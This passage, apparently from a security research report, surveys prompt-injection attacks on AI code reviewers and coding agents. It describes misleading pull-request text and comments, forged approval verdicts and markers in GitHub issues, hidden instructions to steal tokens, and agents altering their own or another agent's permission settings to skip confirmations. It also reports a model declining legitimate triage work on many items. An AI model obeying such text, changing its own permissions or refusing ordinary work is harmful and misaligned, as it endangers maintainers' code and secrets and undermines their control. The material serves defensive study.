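### What happened when the reviewer saw less text

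The researchers removed different parts of the text from the pull requests that had passed review and repeated the review. The table shows how many malicious changes the reviewer still accepted, counting three unclear verdicts as acceptances.

| Text that the reviewer received | Claude Code (17 changes) | CodeRabbit (16 changes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bland description | 1 | 3 |
| Refined metadata and comments | 17 | 15 |
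| Same, without the description | 5 | 11 |
| Same, without the description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Same, without the description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| Same, without any of the three | 1 | 3 |

Removing the description, commit messages and code comments restored detection in every case where they had caused the reviewer to miss a change. The four changes that still went undetected had also passed with a bland description. For Claude Code, most of the influence came from the description. CodeRabbit could be misled by a commit message or a code comment alone, so a project that hides only the description from its reviewer would remain exposed.

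### Conflicting results on code comments

A contributor can make the same false claims in code comments, which stay in the project after the merge. Two studies of such comments reached opposite conclusions.

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested four systems that use language models to find vulnerabilities. The vulnerable code could crash by dereferencing a null pointer. Adding false comments saying the code was safe, without changing the code itself, reversed between 91% and 100% of the systems' correct detections. The most persuasive comments were written as step-by-step security analyses, followed by those that cited evidence from outside the code, such as a scanner's report, which the systems could not check.

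Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that misleading comments had no significant effect on how often models detected vulnerabilities. He wrote 100 short vulnerable programs, added different kinds of comments and gave the programs to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Misleading comments changed detection rates by between −5 and +4 percentage points. One comment, similar to the invoicing example, falsely claimed that a gateway had already validated the input.

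Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **The models.** Wu and Nita-Rotaru's four systems ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Thornton's commercial models included newer and stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6. He also tested three weaker open models and found no significant effect there either, so the age of the models can't be the whole explanation.
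- **The attacker's persistence.** Thornton wrote his comments in advance and never adjusted them. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker could adapt to each system and succeeded if any one of up to 60 comments worked. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, 60 attempts would succeed $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$ of the time. The real attempts were not independent, but a weak average effect and a very high success rate are compatible. A single comment on its first attempt reversed 15% to 37% of detections, depending on its style.
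- **The evidence in the code.** Thornton confirmed that ordinary scanners could find every one of his vulnerabilities, so the code itself contained strong evidence against the comments.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* suggests that the amount of misleading text also matters. Detection of malicious code fell to 53% at one level of misleading comments, but the models treated heavy repetition as a warning sign. This is consistent with Alexopoulos and colleagues' experiment, in which the crude claims failed.

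The studies agree more closely if we separate fixed wording from wording that an attacker has refined. Thornton's largest drop was 5 points and Opus 4.5's drop in the test on 497 files was 7 points, and neither was statistically significant. The strongest models seem fairly resistant to a standard claim that the code is safe, but neither result is much evidence of how they would handle a determined attacker.

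Thornton argues that comments influence a model more when it writes code than when it reviews it, because a reviewer can see the finished code. This is convincing for SQL injection, where the dangerous query is visible, but much less so for the invoice page, where the flaw is a missing condition and the remaining code would be correct if the gateway did its job. Thornton also reports that models missed complex authorisation logic regardless of the comments.

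The newest models in each study were as follows.

| Study | Where the claim appeared | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Prompt, pull request metadata and comments | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Prompt and pull request metadata | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 |
| Liu and Gao | Notes from an analysis tool | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Qwen3.7, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
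| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Code comments | Qwen3-4B |
| Thornton | Code comments | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 |

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6-Sol, which appeared in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. As far as the studies show, no one has yet published a test of refined metadata against models of that generation, and the results for Opus 4.5 don't show whether such metadata would still work.

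### What redaction costs a reviewer

Alexopoulos and colleagues tried redaction only on malicious pull requests that had already succeeded, so they did not measure how it affects honest ones. Redaction is likely to cause the most false alarms on changes to access checks. Without the description, a reviewer of the invoicing change should flag the deleted ownership condition. It would flag the deletion just as strongly if the company really had moved the check to the gateway, and a maintainer would have to find out whether it had.

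Redaction also prevents the reviewer from noticing when the description contradicts the code. Some of the crude attempts failed because the reviewer noticed that a change described as improving security reduced it.

Comments also help reviewers find flaws. Thornton found that removing them lowered detection by the weaker models. In Liu and Gao's experiment, removing the analyser's assurances when they were true lowered detection by 10 points. Thornton got better results by keeping the comments and adding an ordinary scanner's findings, which raised detection to 96.9%. But he had chosen flaws that scanners can find. Scanners found none of the access-control flaws in *ABSENTIA*, so this method would probably do little to help detect a missing ownership check.

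A project can instead hide the claims during part of the review. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested having a separate model call analyse the code without comments, after which the reviewer compares that analysis with the commented code. They also tested a filter that removes only the comments that the visible code can't confirm. Both worked much better than instructing the reviewer to distrust comments, and the filter gave the most consistent protection. The filter would remove the false claim about the gateway, but it would also remove a true one unless the reviewer could see the gateway's configuration.

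Liu and Gao kept the claims but checked each one in a separate call, then showed the reviewer which ones the code contradicted. On functions they had not used before, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model's 6-point improvement was not statistically significant. When the DeepSeek model instead reached a verdict before seeing the notes and then reconsidered, detection rose by only 5 points. A reviewer that first reads the diff alone could therefore change its verdict after reading the description. For the invoicing change, the objection to the deleted condition should stand until someone checks the gateway.

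## Forged approvals and changed agent permissions

A reviewing agent that has read a misleading description still examines the diff before deciding. An attacker can bypass that examination by making the change look already approved, or by changing which actions the agent may take without asking for permission.

So far, authorisation has meant a decision inside the application, such as whether Maria may open invoice 1042. The invoicing company also makes authorisation decisions in its own development. It decides who may merge code into the main branch, and GitHub enforces part of that decision by limiting which accounts can write to the repository. Enforcing the rest may depend on agents that sort issues and review pull requests. The company also decides which commands a coding agent may run without a developer's consent, and the harness enforces this through a configuration file. Injected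 text can weaken both kinds of control without changing the application's code.

### Forged verdicts in issues

On 18 July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary issue in the GitHub repository microsoft/agent-framework. Its raw text contained an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives. According to Nakibly and Babo, who found it in their survey of live attempts, the attacker disguised the comment as an internal note to the project's triage classifier, the model that screens new issues. The attacker instructed the classifier to output the values that would let the issue through, and claimed that someone had already reviewed it. The note used the real names of the classifier's output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the project's workflow.

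A successful attack would have let a stranger's text past a check meant to block it and on to any automated steps that followed, but it would not have merged any code. Nakibly and Babo did not establish whether the live classifier followed the injected instructions.

The survey found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, and 8 of them tried to forge an agent's verdict. Three were issues in Microsoft's Azure SDK for JavaScript that imitated triage instructions to make the agent change the labels on a different pull request and conceal the change. Another was a pull request to Google's adk-python project that contained instructions for the agent to post a comment saying the project's bot had verified the change. If this had worked, the project's own agent would have posted the false statement, so checking who posted it would not have exposed the attacker.

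Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline, using five models in place of the targeted agents and simulated tools that took no real actions. GPT-5.6-Luna, the smallest model, followed 4 of the 8 forged verdicts, and the other four models followed none. Each model had one attempt at each attack, and the researchers wrote the system prompts themselves, so the results only roughly indicate how agents in live projects would behave. Luna's result is still relevant because a small, fast model is a natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue.

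### Approval markers that anyone can type

In some projects, agents leave hidden comments, or markers, for one another. An agent may use one to claim an issue so that the others leave it alone, or to record how far a review has got. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers in 10 projects that record an approval, a change that is ready to merge or a check that an agent bypassed. A review marker among their other examples gives a commit's identifier and a verdict that the commit can be merged automatically.

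These markers are legitimate, but they are plain text in a public discussion, so anyone who can comment can type one. Suppose the invoicing company's reviewing agent posts a marker when it approves a pull request, and a second program checks only for the marker before merging. An outsider could open a pull request that deletes the ownership condition, post the marker, and get the change merged without a review.

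It is not known whether any of the 10 projects would accept a forged marker. Nakibly and Babo did not check whether the programs that read the markers verify who wrote them, and the offline replay did not test this either. They found no attack that copied a project's real marker. The note in microsoft/agent-framework used a format the attacker made up.

A more robust model may not help much here, because 32 of the 47 markers are in two formats that scripts in the projects' agent tooling parse. A script that only searches for a pattern will accept any text that matches it.

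### An exemption stored in Cline's rules

Li and colleagues demonstrated a forged approval that applies to future pull requests. In their scenario, a maintainer asks the coding agent Cline to look at a new issue, warns that it may contain an injection, and tells Cline to print any injected instructions instead of following them. Cline has permission to read and edit files but not to run commands.

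The model recognised the injection and printed it, as the maintainer had asked. The harness then wrongly parsed part of the printed text as the model's own request to write files, and wrote two. The first was a rule file that Cline loads with the system role at the start of each session in the project. It described two named contributors as security experts whose pull requests needed no review because the maintainer had already reviewed the content. The second file changed Cline's settings so that it would run commands and use outside tools without approval.

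The attack succeeded with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though Li and colleagues give no success rate. They showed that the text reached the rule file and the settings, but they don't report a later review in which Cline relied on the exemption. The model correctly identified the attack, but the harness wrote the files anyway.

### Who made the statement

In all of these cases, a program or model may act on a statement of approval without checking who made it. Let $A(c)$ be the set of statements that approve change $c$, and $M$ the set of people and programs entitled to approve it. A merge program could follow either of these rules:

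$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Sound rule:} \quad & mergeable(c) \iff author(t) \in M \ \text{for some } t \in A(c) \\
\text{Faulty rule:} \quad & mergeable(c) \iff A(c) \neq \varnothing
\end{aligned}
$$

The faulty rule doesn't check who gave an approval, only that one exists. Like the invoice query after the agent's edit, it is missing one condition.

Checking the author is harder when the attacker gets a trusted agent to make the statement. In the Cline demonstration, the maintainer's session wrote the rule on the maintainer's computer, so the maintainer owns the file. The harness would need a record of the text's origin to discover that it came from a stranger's issue. Labels have a similar weakness. A label that only maintainers can set is better evidence of approval than a comment, but the Azure attacks targeted an agent that could set labels.

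The same fault can occur between the stages of an automated job. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports on tests by Elad Meged of the security company Novee, who attacked agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. Meged found that harnesses classify something as safe early on, and later stages rely on that classification without rechecking it. When several Codex stages share a workspace, for example, a later stage can treat what an earlier one wrote as trusted. His attack on Anthropic's pipeline exploited a mistaken classification to obtain secrets, but it doesn't show that anyone could merge code the same way.

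### Agents that can change their own permissions

The settings that limit an agent are often stored in files that the agent can edit. Li and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 harnesses they studied could change their own configuration in automatic mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval at each step. Claude Code and Aider still asked the user first.

A configuration file can list the commands an agent may run. Depending on the harness, it can also add instructions to the context, specify which folders skills load from, connect the agent to outside tools and set commands to run automatically. Changes to these settings remain after the developer restarts the agent.

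Asking the user first doesn't help if a different agent makes the change. In Li and colleagues' demonstration with a commit message, a maintainer uses Claude Code for larger tasks and keeps Aider running in the background. She reviews and merges a pull request whose code is harmless, but one of its commit messages contains a false formatting rule in a part that GitHub's default view cuts off.

When she later asks Claude Code to correct the project's formatting, it follows the false rule and adds a comment to a source file. Aider treats the comment as an instruction from her and edits Claude Code's project settings. Claude Code can then run certain shell commands without asking for confirmation. Both harnesses normally ask before changing their own settings, but here Aider changes Claude Code's.

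The commit message changed the agent's execution policy, the rules on what the agent may run, but not the application's access checks. The demonstration depended on a particular combination of tools, with Aider watching the project's files. Li and colleagues report no success rate.

### CVE-2025-53773 in GitHub Copilot

Copilot once had a simpler version of this flaw, in which the agent could switch off its own confirmations. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how security researcher Johann Rehberger found it in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Copilot could write to files in the open project without approval, and a setting in one of those files could disable every confirmation. Rehberger planted text in a source file and asked Copilot about the file. Copilot changed the setting, then ran a command on his computer without asking. The setting was experimental, but it was included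 in the standard version of the editor.

VS Code showed users the agent's edits and let them keep or undo each one. But GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the editor had already saved the edit to disk by then, and that it reloaded some settings as soon as they changed. In a related attack, a GitHub tester got Copilot to alter a settings file, and a program opened before he could review the edit.

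Microsoft's advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. An attack required a user to trigger the planted text. The advisory, last revised in September 2025, lists the flaw as not exploited, so the public evidence consists of researchers' demonstrations.

### What has been fixed

Only the forged verdicts come from observed attacks, and the outcome of those attacks is unknown. The table lists them separately from the demonstrations and gives the status of each fix.

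| Weakness | Evidence | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agents that accept forged verdicts | 8 attempts on live projects, with unknown results | No fix reported; all 8 texts were still online on 10 November 2026 |
| Approval markers that anyone can copy | Legitimate markers in 10 projects; no forged copy observed or tested | No fix reported |
| Exemption from review and changed settings in Cline | Demonstration | Not known whether Cline's later release stops this attack |
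| Commit message that leads to changed permissions in Claude Code | Demonstration | No specific fix reported |
| Copilot switching off its own confirmations | Demonstration; Microsoft listed no exploitation | Fixed in August 2025 |

Microsoft's advisory lists Visual Studio 2022, a separate product from VS Code, as fixed in version 17.14.12. It doesn't list VS Code, but Embrace The Red reports that Microsoft's August update fixed the flaw Rehberger had demonstrated in VS Code.

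According to GitHub, VS Code now also prevents the agent from editing files outside the open project. This alone would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, because the setting he used was inside the project. A more relevant protection requires confirmation before the agent edits sensitive files, including configuration files. When GitHub described this protection, it was only in the preview version of VS Code.

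### From a changed rule to a weakened access check

Once some accounts are exempt from review, an attacker can delete the ownership condition himself and submit the change from one of them, without having to mislead a coding agent into deleting it. He also doesn't need a persuasive description. In the tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, the attacker had to refine the text of each pull request to suit the reviewer, whereas a single exemption could cover every later pull request from the same account.

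The exemption helps the attacker less if GitHub requires a maintainer to approve the change, though the maintainer won't see a warning from the agent. If a program merges whatever the agent approves, as in the Codex demonstration with the override file, there may be no other check.

An attacker can also change the agent's permissions so that it runs commands without asking the developer to confirm them. The invoicing company's agent can already edit the invoice code, so it doesn't need new permissions to delete the ownership condition. But it might then need to run a command to commit the change and send it to GitHub. If it also had a suitable credential, it could open or merge a pull request. Without the attacker's new setting, the developer would have to confirm each command and might notice that something was wrong.

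None of these demonstrations went on to weaken an access check in an application. The steps are plausible because researchers have shown several of them separately, but there is no measured success rate for the whole sequence.

If such an attack succeeded, restoring the ownership condition would repair the invoice page but leave the attacker's changes to the agent's rules and settings in place. The developer would also have to find and reverse those changes, or the next pull request could remove the condition again.

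## Why injected text is hard to tell from legitimate project text

To stop or undo an attack, the developer has to recognise the planted text. Searching the invoicing project for instructions to agents would also find many written by honest colleagues. Legitimate projects also contain comments hidden from human readers and thousands of unsigned commits. A false claim about the gateway looks the same as a true one.

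### Ordinary projects give agents orders

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder of 26.3% of them. Language models split the files into statements and classified them. About 81% of the projects with such files mark at least one rule as mandatory, and about 78% forbid something. The most common kind of directive is a plain command without emphasis, and 74% of directives give no reason.

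A planted rule that queries should fetch records by ID number alone would blend in with legitimate project text, even if it contained the word "must" and no explanation.

A legitimate rule can also have an odd-looking origin. Almost a quarter of the commits that touched these files carry a coding agent's mark. Some development tools also write to the files. The web framework Next.js, for example, inserts a warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training. If a new rule appears after the invoicing company updates a dependency, it could be a helpful note or an attack.

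It isn't always clear which lines are instructions. "Queries filter by account" could describe the existing code or tell the agent how to write new code. Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' answers. When reference material such as lists of commands was excluded, his labels of "description" or "rule" matched the models' in 82–83% of cases. A filter that removed instructions and kept information would have to make this distinction for every line.

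### What the maintainer sees and what the agent sees

The forged triage note in the previous section was in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but most agents receive. Nakibly and Babo give another example from July 2026, an issue in Google's Gemini CLI project. A maintainer reading the page sees only a bug report about a crash when an API key contains special characters. The raw text also contains a comment addressed to the agent that checks for duplicate issues. The comment names the agent's real shell tool and instructs the agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

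Whether text is hidden depends on where someone views it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, therefore defines an injection's visibility relative to a specified view. An HTML comment in a README doesn't show on the project's front page but does appear in the diff that added it. A comment in the invoicing application's Python code is visible in both the file and the diff, so a reviewer who doesn't catch its false claim about the gateway has either skipped the comment or believed it.

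Hidden text is a poor warning sign of injection because legitimate projects use it too. Many put guidance for contributors in HTML comments in their templates for issues and pull requests, and GitHub copies those comments into each new one.

### A census of hidden text

Nakibly and Babo studied how often hidden text on GitHub is addressed to AI agents, and for what purpose. They collected all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. They added about 47.6 million items, including comments and reviews, from a public archive going back to August 2025. After they filtered out routine markers from known bots, 4.9 million of the 142.7 million items (3.4%) contained hidden text.

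Searching for suspicious phrases had not worked, partly because on a site for programmers, people who use a phrase from a known attack are usually discussing the attack. The researchers searched a month of data for 3,721 phrases. Filtering left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false positives. The false positives included 53 coincidences of ordinary English, 29 vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 tests of detectors and filters.

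They used language models instead. GPT-5.6-Luna screened the items with hidden text and flagged 34,448. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, rechecked the flagged items using more context and kept 13,141. In 7,890 of these, all the hidden text came from the project's own templates, so the person who filed the item hadn't written it. The researchers reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained text directed at AI agents.

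| Use of the hidden text | Confirmed findings | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| A project directing its own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent claims an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A request that Copilot write its review in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | A rule that agents must not fill in the section meant for a human |
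| Attack | 43 (2%) | An order to send the agent's credentials to an outside server |

The wording of an attack can be almost the same as that of a legitimate instruction. In one project, an automated job instructs the reviewing agent to change a pull request's title, with no confirmation needed. In another project's README, hidden text instructs any coding agent to carry out a long installation and training procedure without asking its user. Nakibly and Babo count only the README as an attack, because it addresses other people's agents and removes a safeguard that protects those people. They define an attack as text meant to make another party's agent act against that party. To apply this definition, a reader has to know who wrote the text and whose agent will read it, and the text may not show either.

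Terra labelled 1,019 of the items left after the template check as attacks, and human reviewers confirmed 32 of them, or 3%. Of the rest, 830 were false positives, 101 were projects directing their own agents, and 56 steered or restricted agents without attacking them. The reviewers confirmed 43 attacks in total, and Terra had mislabelled the other 11 as attempts to steer what an agent writes.

Between June and September 2026, projects' legitimate use of hidden text to direct their own agents rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, while attacks showed no clear trend. An agent that learns to distrust all hidden instructions will therefore interfere with more and more legitimate work.

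### A feature request with a backdoor

Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal secrets and 16 were attempts to use the agent for another task that benefited the attacker. The remaining 8 were the forged verdicts described in the previous section. Nakibly and Babo describe no attempt to remove an access check from an application.

The closest case is in Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord. Players ask the bot for new features, the bot files their requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent build them. One player's request for a new command contained hidden text telling the agent to make the command also award that player a million points, and to keep this from reviewers. This resembles a weakened authorisation rule more than the thefts do, because it would give one user a privilege that the owner never granted.

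The attacker needs no technical trick because this agent's job is to treat a user's request as a specification. The request for secrecy reveals the attacker's intent, but a more careful attacker could leave it out. Nakibly and Babo don't report whether the agent built the feature.

In the offline replay of the 43 attacks, each of the five models received every item twice, once as raw text and once with the HTML comments removed. An action counted as following the attack only if the model took it when the hidden text was present and not when it was removed.

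| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection | Followed it after comments were stripped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Luna had flagged all 43 attacks in the census during an earlier screening, when its task was to look for injections. It still followed 8 of them (19%), one only in part, when its task was to sort issues or run a job. The model in Liu and Gao's code-review experiment showed a similar gap between checking notes and using them.

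Opus followed none of the injected instructions, but it gave no answer to about half the items, so it didn't complete the legitimate task on those either. It still gave no answer to six of them after the researchers removed the hidden text.

None of the models followed the Kings_Herald request. This is weak evidence that they would refuse to build such a feature, because building it takes many steps and the replay recorded only each model's first response.

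### The arithmetic of false alarms

The census found one attack in about 3.3 million items. At that rate, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Let $p$ be the share of items that contain an attack, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of honest items that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{f\,(1-p)}{d\,p}$$

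Suppose the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest items:

$$\frac{0.001}{0.99} \times 3{,}300{,}000 \approx 3{,}300$$

A maintainer would see about 3,300 false alarms for each real attack. Across the census, the detector would raise roughly 143,000 alarms to find 42 or 43 attacks. To reach one false alarm per attack, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 3 in 10 million legitimate items.

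Searching only items with hidden text greatly reduces the number of false alarms. Among the 4.9 million such items, about one in 114,000 was an attack, so the same detector would raise about 115 false alarms per attack. This search would miss attacks in visible text.

The odds of an attack also differ between projects. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Four of them were in Gemini CLI, the latest at number 28,901 in the project's sequence of issues and pull requests. That is roughly one attack per 7,200 issues and pull requests, or about seven false alarms per attack. The true rate may be higher, since the census covered only part of the project's history. An alarm that would be useless across GitHub could therefore be worth reading in Gemini CLI.

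Real detectors may also do worse than the one in this calculation. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three on an instruction with no harmful content, placed inside an ordinary document. They scored it between 0.003 and 0.070, where a score near 1 indicates an injection. One of them had scored the same instruction 0.523 when it appeared alone, so the legitimate text around it made it look safer. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that a detector may respond to instruction-like wording even if the text does not influence the model's response. A detector with both weaknesses would flag many legitimate instructions in the invoicing company's files and might miss a mildly worded rule to stop filtering by account.

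### What the census could not count

Nakibly and Babo's census would not include the false comment about the gateway, which is visible in a source file and neither contains an instruction nor addresses an AI. They counted only hidden text in issues, pull requests, comments, reviews and READMEs, and left out visible text, code, commit messages and instruction files.

Their coverage of comments and reviews was also thin, because these came only from the archive, which held about 2% of GitHub's issues in August 2026. The human reviewers never saw any attack that the screening models missed.

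The 43 attacks are therefore a minimum for GitHub as a whole, but one in 3.3 million is not an estimate of the rate in code comments or commit messages. Attacks there could be rarer, because a maintainer usually has to merge the text, or more common, because the text stays in the project and every later agent may read it. READMEs, which maintainers control, offer a partial comparison. Four of the two million most popular projects had a hidden attack in their README, and two of the four were renamed copies of the other two.

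Researchers couldn't count misleading statements in the same way, because they would have to check whether each claim was true of its project, and they can't always do that by reading the repository.

### Forged authors and valid signatures

The author's name on a commit doesn't reliably separate a colleague's claim from a stranger's. As the forged PHP commits showed, Git records whatever name and email address the user has set. GitHub then matches the email address to an account and shows that account as the author. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma, Kancherla and colleagues, 2025) notes that a forged commit doesn't appear in the activity overview of either the attacker or the person whose name it carries, so the victim may never learn of it. The date is just as easy to forge, according to ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy*.

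An attacker could put the lead developer's name on a commit whose message claims that the ownership check has moved. An agent that runs `git log` receives the name and message as plain text, with no signature check by default. SC Media reports a demonstration in which a Claude-based reviewer approved malicious code under a trusted developer's forged name. The workflow's own rules called for automatic approval of well-known names, so the result is stronger evidence about that rule than about the model's judgement.

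A developer can sign a commit with a cryptographic key, and GitHub marks it "Verified" if the signature matches a key on their account, but most developers don't sign their commits. Sharma and colleagues examined five years of commits in 60 popular projects, excluding those made by bots or through GitHub's website, and found that only about 10% were verified. The share was 28.35% in security projects and 2.55% in machine-learning projects. Unsigned commits carry no label by default, according to GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*. A user can turn on vigilant mode, which marks unsigned commits in their name as "Unverified".

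A missing signature is very weak evidence that a commit is forged. About 90% of honest commits are unsigned, so even if every forged commit is unsigned, a missing signature multiplies the odds of forgery by only $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$.

A valid signature can also mislead. A stranger who corrects a spelling mistake in an invoicing company's repository can sign the commit with his own key and get GitHub's "Verified" label. The label shows that his account made the commit, not that the company trusts him. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* adds that GitHub signs commits made through its website, and that a "Partially verified" signature doesn't guarantee the named author's consent.

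Signing a commit doesn't make its message true. The lead developer might sign a commit mistakenly believing that the gateway checks ownership. If a planted comment misleads her coding agent, the agent's commit may also carry her valid signature.

### Claims about systems outside the repository

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that the usual description of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, misses attacks that rely on a false claim. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. That sentence is harmless if the approval exists, and an agent that ignores all such sentences will also ignore real approvals.

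Researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed the assistant had prior authority to act. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails in each pair apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors received only the email, so they couldn't check the claim against what the user had authorised. A filter that reads only the invoicing project's comments has the same problem.

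Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a formal version of the argument. In a state of the world $w$, an agent with means of verification $V$ observes

$$O_V(w) = (z_V(w), u_V(w))$$

where $z_V$ is the evidence it has verified and $u_V$ is everything else. Let $w_1$ be a world in which the gateway checks ownership and $w_2$ one in which it doesn't and an attacker wrote the comment. If the agent can't inspect the gateway, it may observe exactly the same thing in both, so it must delete the condition with the same probability $q$:

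$$P(\text{delete} \mid w_1) = P(\text{delete} \mid w_2) = q$$

The agent then keeps an unnecessary condition with probability $1-q$ in $w_1$ and deletes a necessary one with probability $q$ in $w_2$. These error rates add up to 1, so training the agent to be more or less trusting lowers one only by raising the other.

The proof doesn't show that such a pair of worlds always exists, because that depends on what the agent can verify. One error is also much worse than the other here, since an unnecessary condition makes the query slightly more complicated, while a missing one exposes every customer's invoices. An agent should therefore set $q$ close to zero for access checks, even though the same distrust would make it useless at reading ordinary documentation.

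### Signals that still help

Provenance, the record of who wrote a text and how it arrived, is informative even though attackers can forge parts of it. In Nakibly and Babo's census, 95 of the confirmed findings came from accounts that GitHub listed as having no association with the project. Of these, 29 (31%) were attacks, compared with 2% of all findings. Account age was much less informative. The attackers' accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack.

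None of the attacks came from an account listed as a contributor, but an account can get that label by having a single spelling correction merged. *The Devil is in the Context* also cautions that content from a trusted source isn't necessarily benign.

Another useful sign of injection is a mismatch with the task. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) observes that injected sentences conflict with the user's instruction even when they fit the text around them. For example, finding duplicate issues does not require copying an access token, and adding a chat command does not require enriching the player who suggested it.

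The mismatch is harder to see in the invoicing case because the developer asked the agent to let Sam open invoices, which involves editing the ownership condition. The edit goes too far, though, because the request concerned support staff and the deletion affects every customer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether agents keep to the limits of a request by putting an authorised and an unauthorised request in the same email thread. GPT-5.2 also carried out the unauthorised one in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated the limit explicitly, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The test used requests to send email, but the results suggest that a developer should state who must not gain access as well as who should.

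An attacker can also spread the text over several places so that each part looks harmless, as *The Devil is in the Context* notes. For example, the attacker might write in a comment that the gateway checks ownership, and add a recommendation to remove duplicate checks to a style guide. Neither conflicts with the task until the agent combines them and removes the ownership check as a duplicate.

A claim that can be tested is more useful still, because the developer can check it without knowing who wrote it or why. The developer can set up a test copy of the application behind the gateway and remove the ownership condition from that copy, so that only the gateway can stop Tom from seeing another customer's invoice. The developer then logs in as Tom and requests invoice 1042. If Maria's invoice comes back, the comment is false, whether an attacker planted it or a colleague forgot to update it.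 If the gateway refuses the request, the developer still has to find out whether any requests reach the application without passing through the gateway.

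## Defences and what each one stops

A developer can test a single claim about a gateway, but a coding agent may read hundreds of comments in a week, and nobody will check them all. Some defences keep hostile text from influencing the agent, and others catch the bad edit before release. Catching the edit matters more for access checks, because an attacker can mislead the agent in many ways but always needs the server to accept a request it should refuse.

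### How well current models and harnesses resist

Isbarov and colleagues built *GitInject* to attack review agents in real build pipelines. Each run created a GitHub repository, installed a workflow that calls the agent, submitted a hostile pull request or issue, and inspected the result. They tried eleven attacks on Cline and on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Five were meant to steal a credential, four to make the agent miss a flaw, one to list the owner's private repositories, and one to run up the owner's bill.

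The attacks on the reviewer come closest to weakening access checks. The pull request adds code meant to prevent cross-site request forgery, but the time the code takes to compare the secret token with the one in the request can reveal the token. An instruction file in the same pull request narrows the scope of the review. Claude flagged the comparison when the file was absent, but reported that the code handled tokens properly when it was present.

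The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model, excluding the billing attack and the tests of Cline. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and on GitHub each one either worked every time or failed every time.

| Model | Attacks in pull request or issue text | Attacks in an instruction file |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
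| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Several models refused an instruction in a pull request's description but obeyed the same instruction in an instruction file. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did not obey it in either place. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, obeyed both instruction files, so a maintainer can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

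Five failures in a row are also weak evidence of safety. If an attack fails in all of $n$ runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown rate, is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For $n = 5$ this is 43.4%. Bringing it down to 1% would take about 380 failures with no success.

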